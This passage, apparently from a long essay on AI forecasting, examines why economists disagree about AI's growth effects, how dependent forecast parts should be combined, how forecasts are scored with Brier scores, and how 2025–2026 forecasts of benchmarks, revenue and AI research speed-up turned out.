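The economist Tom Cunningham had looked at published forecasts and reached the opposite conclusion. Karger and colleagues quote him: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) calculates that by 2035 the gap between the extremes would be worth nearly a quadrillion dollars.

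The forecasts assume very different AI. The lowest comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, within ten years. The highest comes from Epoch AI's GATE model, in which AI can automate most tasks within two decades. A model by Korinek and Suh, in which AI can do everything within 20 years, produces growth of about 18% a year. Many of the low forecasts assume AI close to what existed when they were made, so they don't contradict forecasts about AGI.

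Different assumptions about AI can't explain the whole range, however. Epoch AI reports that growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. If Acemoglu's result grew in proportion to the number of tasks, automating 30% of them would add about half a percentage point to annual growth. This comparison is crude, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it. The gap reflects a disagreement about economics. GATE allows for enormous investment in chips, which supply more and more AI labour, while Acemoglu adds up the savings on existing tasks.

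The two studies also compare different people. Cunningham compared models whose builders chose their own assumptions about AI. Karger and colleagues gave all their respondents the same three scenarios, and few expected explosive growth under any of them. Cunningham could therefore be at least partly right about why GATE and Acemoglu differ, even if Karger and colleagues are right about why two economists in their survey differ.

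After reading the study, the blogger behind Bayesian Investor did the same exercise for a single forecast, and thought most of the difference from the median respondent probably came from expecting AI to spread faster through the economy. This fits Karger and colleagues' finding, but it is only one person's view.

### Could the scenarios have produced the result?

Kim and Leo both gave rapid progress a 40% chance but expected growth of 3% and 8% respectively, so they seemed to disagree only about economics. But Kim might have been picturing AI that does most office work, and Leo AI that can also run factories and invent new industries. If each would accept the other's growth figure for the kind of AI the other had in mind, their disagreement is about capabilities. The variance method would still attribute all of it to economic effects.

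Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Each scenario combines research, software, creative work and robotics, and respondents had to choose the best overall match. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one person could imagine AI that only just qualifies while another imagines something far beyond it. The researchers think the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly made the same changes, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. That rules out very different pictures of AI, but respondents could still have differed in how advanced they imagined it to be.

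A draft by Cunningham (2026), *Taking AGI Literally*, gives some reason to suspect such differences. Cunningham admits to having worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. Cunningham now thinks this might happen and that, if it did, "things would go bananas". Some of the economists in the survey may also have read about AI that surpasses people at most tasks but pictured a very good assistant.

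Merging the slow and moderate scenarios is another problem. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%, but the method counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about effects rather than pace. The error is probably small. If economists' probabilities of moderate rather than slow progress typically vary by 30 percentage points, and moderate progress adds 0.6 points of growth, their forecasts would vary by about 0.18 points. Counting that variation as disagreement about pace would raise pace's share of the variance from 0.3% to about 1.5%.

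"Disagreement about effects" also includes disagreements unrelated to AI. For example, two economists who expect different levels of immigration will forecast different growth in every scenario. The appendix shows that 10.5 of the 16.1 points come from the merged slow and moderate scenario and 5.6 from the rapid one. The count least favourable to effects includes only the rapid scenario, which leaves 5.6 points for effects against 1.5 for pace. If more than about a third of those 5.6 points came from people picturing different AI, pace would be the larger source of disagreement.

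The result is much weaker for 2050, because the scenarios stop at 2030. Two people who accept the rapid scenario can still disagree about whether AI will stall in 2031 or keep improving for another twenty years. The method has to count this disagreement about capabilities as one about effects. This may partly explain why disagreement within scenarios about labour force participation rises from 11.6% of the variance for 2030 to 39.7% for 2050.

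One comparison does support the finding for 2030. In February 2026, LEAP's panellists answered a shorter version of the survey. The median economist among them gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main study, but forecast the same 2.5% growth to 2030. Different economists answered the two surveys, so this isn't a clean test, but the result is what we would expect if beliefs about the pace of AI progress had little influence on economists' growth forecasts.

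A better test would describe each scenario more narrowly, by listing the tasks that AI can do in 2030, 2040 and 2050. Researchers could then compare each person's growth forecasts under two scenarios, which would remove the effect of their views about immigration and other matters unrelated to AI. If people still disagreed as much, they would be disagreeing about economics.

### When the parts depend on each other

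A tree gives the wrong answer if the forecaster treats related questions as independent. For example, when AGI arrives and how fast takeoff is are related in at least two ways.

Gradual progress before AGI can make AGI arrive sooner, because useful early systems speed up research. They also attract investment, as *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* points out. Suppose AGI needs 20 years of research at today's pace. If early systems double the pace after eight years, the remaining 12 years of work take six, and AGI arrives after 14 years rather than the 20 it would take without AI's help.

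A reader of the essay showed that the argument depends on what one holds fixed. Suppose instead that a system halfway to AGI arrives after 20 years whether progress is gradual or sudden. AGI then follows at once if takeoff is sudden, but if takeoff is gradual, AGI might take another ten years, or five if the early systems speed up the work, which would put it at 25 years. Another reader pointed out that extra investment doesn't bring AGI closer if researchers already have all the resources they can use.

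Early arrival, in turn, can make the takeoff after it faster. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its authors call a rough research note, gives two reasons. The first, a familiar one, is that if improvements are hard to achieve, AGI will arrive late and takeoff will be slow. The second is that an early takeoff would probably rely on better software, while a later one would be more likely to depend on building chip factories. AI can speed up its own development through either of these or through better chip designs, but software is the fastest route and probably the first that AI will automate. Davidson's 2023 model also linked early AGI with a fast takeoff.

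These two effects are compatible because they concern different periods. Useful early systems could bring AGI forward by years, and capabilities could then rise very quickly once AI had automated AI research.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2036, and that AI is equally likely to take one year or eight to get from there to superintelligence. Multiplying the probabilities gives each combination a 25% chance, but that is correct only if the two questions are unrelated:

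| Arrival and length of takeoff | Superintelligence | If unrelated | If early arrival makes takeoff faster | If early arrival makes takeoff slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, one year | 2029 | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 2028, eight years | 2036 | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 2036, one year | 2037 | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 2036, eight years | 2044 | 25% | 40% | 10% |

All three versions give each arrival date and each length of takeoff a 50% chance, and all three have the same average date for superintelligence. But the chance of superintelligence in 2029 ranges from 10% to 40%. The correct calculation uses a conditional probability:

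P(early and fast) = P(early) × P(fast, if early)

In the fourth column, a fast takeoff has an 80% chance if AGI arrives early, so the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. If this version is right, a forecaster who multiplies 50% by 50% underestimates both the chance of having almost no time to prepare and the chance of having until the 2040s.

Economic outcomes can depend on each other too. Under rapid progress, the median economist in the survey expected 3.5% growth in the late 2040s and 55% labour force participation in 2050, but many economists may not expect that combination. About a quarter of them expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 under rapid progress, and this group's median for participation in 2050 was 46.6%, compared with 58% for the others. A government that planned for 55% would be preparing for a future that neither group considered the most likely. To avoid this, a survey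 can ask each person to describe a few complete futures and give a probability for each, instead of asking for every number separately.

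## Scoring forecasts and revising the right part

A forecaster who answers each question separately can check each answer separately. If they predict test results well but adoption badly, they know that the adoption part of their next forecast needs more work.

### Yes-or-no forecasts

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

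In a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people forecast what would happen in 2025. Some questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Epoch AI published the median answers and the outcomes, which give these scores:

| Would OpenAI raise its rating? | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
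| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. If OpenAI had not changed the second rating, the average would have been 0.12.

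Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and says so has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. Saying 10% to sound more decisive raises the expected score to 0.25.

### Dates and quantities

One can score a forecast of a date or quantity by checking where the outcome fell in the forecaster's distribution. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) gives her median as 24 hours, her 20th percentile as about 15 hours and her 80th as about 40.

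METR's November results suggest a horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, which is at Cotra's 80th percentile. A well-calibrated forecaster should expect a fifth of outcomes to land at or above their 80th percentile, so this is a mild miss. The measurement is also rough. ErnestScribbler found that an error of a factor of 2.3 is possible, so the true horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

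The percentiles at which outcomes fall in a forecaster's distributions become informative when there are many of them. If most outcomes land in the top fifth, the forecasts are too low. If they cluster at both ends, the ranges are too narrow.

About a third of the people in the AI Digest survey gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over seven questions, 77% of the ranges did, but the share was 87% for one programming test and only 58% for AI companies' revenue. All the ranges for a question are scored against the same outcome, so one surprising result can make most of them miss. A hundred people answering seven questions therefore provide much less evidence than seven hundred forecasts of separate outcomes.

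### When the event hasn't happened yet

A forecast with a median of 2028 isn't wrong when 2028 ends without the event, because the forecaster gave later dates a 50% chance. It can still receive a score each year if we treat it as a series of yes-or-no forecasts. Suppose Olga expects a capability early and Pavel expects it late, and it arrives in 2028:

| Arrived by the end of | Olga's probability | Pavel's probability | Outcome | Olga's score | Pavel's score |
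|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 2% | No | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
| 2027 | 30% | 5% | No | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| 2028 | 50% | 10% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.81 |

After two years Pavel's average is far better, at 0.001 against Olga's 0.05. After three years Olga's is better, at 0.12 against Pavel's 0.27. Until the event happens, the person who gave it the lower probabilities always has the better score, so a sceptic's good record on an open question is weak evidence.

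Once 2027 has ended without the capability, Olga should also lower her 50% to 29% (20/70), because the 30% she gave to earlier dates has been ruled out.

Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated, with no humans necessary, by the end of 2026. In September, METR thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could do this. If the year ends without full automation, Cotra's Brier score will be 0.01, little different from the 0.0001 for someone who said 1%. Cotra thought full automation much more likely within three to five years, and that forecast will be a better test.

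### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

The AI Digest's respondents came mostly from its newsletter and its followers on X, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Even so, they were not consistently too optimistic about AI:

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual rise as a share of the forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
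| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | About 13% |

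The largest error was about revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that explains only part of the error. Epoch AI calculates that revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to $19.2 billion at most, but it grew 4.8-fold.

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, but it combines forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards. Epoch AI's own analyst also forecast too high, expecting a score clearly above 50% in May 2025.

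People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the test results about as accurately as people who expected it later, so a year of results couldn't show which group had the better timeline. Two forecasters can expect the same scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter for HLMI.

### Forecasts that were too low

Respondents with better credentials have also underestimated progress on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in the institute's earlier work, both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

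LEAP's experts then did the same with LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, two more than earlier models had collectively solved. The forecast was still far too low, but that gain doesn't amount to five years of progress.

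*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also forecast, from data up to April 2026, that the horizon without written reasoning would be above 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes.

Cotra's January forecast also looked too low within weeks. The longest measured horizon was about five hours when she made it, so her median of 24 hours implied 2.3 doublings during the year. In February, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was already 1.3 doublings above five hours. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November results suggest 40 hours, which is between her two guesses, so she may have revised too far, as the AI Digest's respondents did after o3.

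LEAP's experts probably forecast too low as well. They expected the longest 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, while the median forecast was 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The last 80% figure on METR's original chart is still Claude Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes, from May. That is already above the public's forecast, and another 10% increase would put it above the experts' forecast.

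Better models have almost certainly passed that level. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview. If recent models have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and their 80% horizon is about a fifth as long, as it was for Mythos Preview, then the 80% horizon is now nearly eight hours. The median expert didn't expect models to reach eight hours until 2030. The current figure is an estimate, though, and METR's new tasks make the comparison with the old chart less exact.

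METR's tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. A test can therefore stop giving useful measurements before the forecast's deadline. Whoever writes the question should name a replacement test in advance, or state that passing the highest level the test can reliably measure resolves the question.

### Forecasts that were too high

*AI 2027* is the best-known example. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario. With more data, they raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

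A commenter on tdo's post noted that one of the scenario's curves reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. The longest actual 80% horizon was only 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. Another commenter pointed out that the scenario had SWE-bench Verified at 85% by the end of August 2025. The best score was about 75% at that point and 80.9% at the end of the year.

These comparisons show that the scenario ran too fast, but they don't show how good the forecasts behind it were. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, describes it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. If that was right, there was about a four-in-five chance that progress would be slower than the scenario.

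An overall pace can also hide large differences between parts of a forecast. A commenter on Second Thoughts notes that, by the project's estimate, the speed-up from AI's help was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while AI companies' revenue was 80% of its predicted level. According to a reply, revenue later passed the prediction.

Naam argues more broadly that forecasts based on tests are too high. After matching the models, Naam finds that 80% horizons estimated from test scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. If real work turns out to be harder than the tests, a correct forecast of METR's results is still correct, but anyone who used it to forecast what AI would do in an office needs to revise how they inferred office performance from test results.

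### Which part the news changes

Revising a forecast works best in four steps:

1. Before looking at the news, write down what each part of the forecast implied about it.
2. Ask which part the news bears on, and how likely the news would have been if that part was right and if it was wrong.
3. Change that part, and change others only if there is a reason for the link.
4. Recalculate the overall forecast.

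| News | Part to revise | What it says little about |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a milestone early | The dates of later milestones in similar work | How fast firms adopt AI |
| AI measurably speeds up AI research | The speed of takeoff, and the dates of milestones that depend on research | Whether AI can learn work that is hard to check |
| A survey finds more use than expected | The speed of spread | When new capabilities will arrive |
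| An approach fails | The chance of arrival if there are few other routes, or the date if there are many | How fast firms adopt existing systems |

The AI Digest's respondents forecast most test scores fairly well but expected only half the actual revenue. They had more reason to revise their estimates of how fast customers would pay for AI than of how fast the models would improve.

Sometimes news shows that a forecast needs revising but not which part to revise. Davidson points out that someone who accepts that progress has sped up, but doubts that AI added much research labour, must explain the speed-up another way. Unless hiring or computing power also grew faster, the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which would strengthen another part of the feedback from better AI to faster research.

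The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update shows how to revise a forecast openly. The project traced the change to new models, METR's revised tasks and two inputs. Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the horizon needed to automate coding. A reader could accept the new doubling time without accepting the lower horizon.

Both versions of the forecast also need to use the same statistic, such as the median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes newspapers for comparing its old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new median. The median was already later than the most likely year in the original forecast, so the comparison made his change of mind look larger than it was.

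### The acceleration the AI Futures Project missed

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the project's dates had moved only slightly earlier and that its authors felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, they inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's study of Anthropic. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

If the inference is right, the 4% forecast scores 0.92, close to the worst possible. Events with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25, so one miss doesn't discredit a model that makes many predictions. But the speed-up from AI research is central to this model and affects every later date. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speed-up is now five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although it had been the scenario's weakest prediction earlier in the year.

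How far the project should have revised its dates depends on how much it trusted METR's estimate. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting what it did if the speed-up from AI was really 1.7-fold or more. The chance that the speed-up is real then depends on the starting probability and on how easily METR could have reached the same result by mistake:

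| Chance of the same report if the speed-up was smaller | Starting from 4% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 56% | 77% |
| 5% | 33% | 57% |
| 10% | 20% | 40% |

The 4% came from the model alone, and a forecaster who allowed for mistakes in the model might have started from 10%. Suppose an SAR has a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if the speed-up is real, and a 30% chance if it isn't. The forecaster should then consider arrival by that date more likely than not only if the speed-up has at least a 44% chance of being real. Several entries in the table meet that condition and several don't. The numbers are invented, and a smaller speed-up would also bring the date forward somewhat, but the example shows that the project's new date for an SAR is reasonable, though not the only reasonable one.

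Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are revising too quickly, after at first largely endorsing METR's findings. One of his arguments is that Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive. In a model he uses, twice the expected computing power makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, which would still leave a 1.6-fold speed-up to explain. Tadepalli suspects that computing power accounts for half of the doubling in the pace of progress. That would require about three times the expected amount, if each further doubling of computing power helped equally.

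Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes researchers as productive as Anthropic's staff report. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates from this that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast with the latest AI, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. The comparison leaves out the help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI may differ from Anthropic, but the result is a good reason to give the smaller speed-up more weight.

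His strongest objection concerns TED-AI. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research, and its findings don't show how quickly an AI researcher would lead to AI that beats experts in law, medicine and management. Yet a forecaster who gives SAR a 55% chance of arriving before 2028 and TED-AI a 35% chance, the bottom of the project's range, must think TED-AI has a 64% chance of arriving before 2028 if SAR does. The METR study supports moving TED-AI's date earlier by about as much as SAR's, but a forecaster needs separate evidence for the short gap between them, especially evidence about work that is hard to check.

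The project didn't know which input had failed. In that situation, a forecaster should usually widen the new distribution as well as shift it earlier, because the same fault could make the next forecast either too early or too late.

The new forecasts can be scored at the end of 2027, but only if nobody has substantially slowed AI development by then. A 60% forecast of SAR would score 0.16 if SAR arrived and 0.36 if it didn't. If governments or companies impose a long pause, the forecast should get no score, like the persuasion question that couldn't be answered after OpenAI changed its categories.
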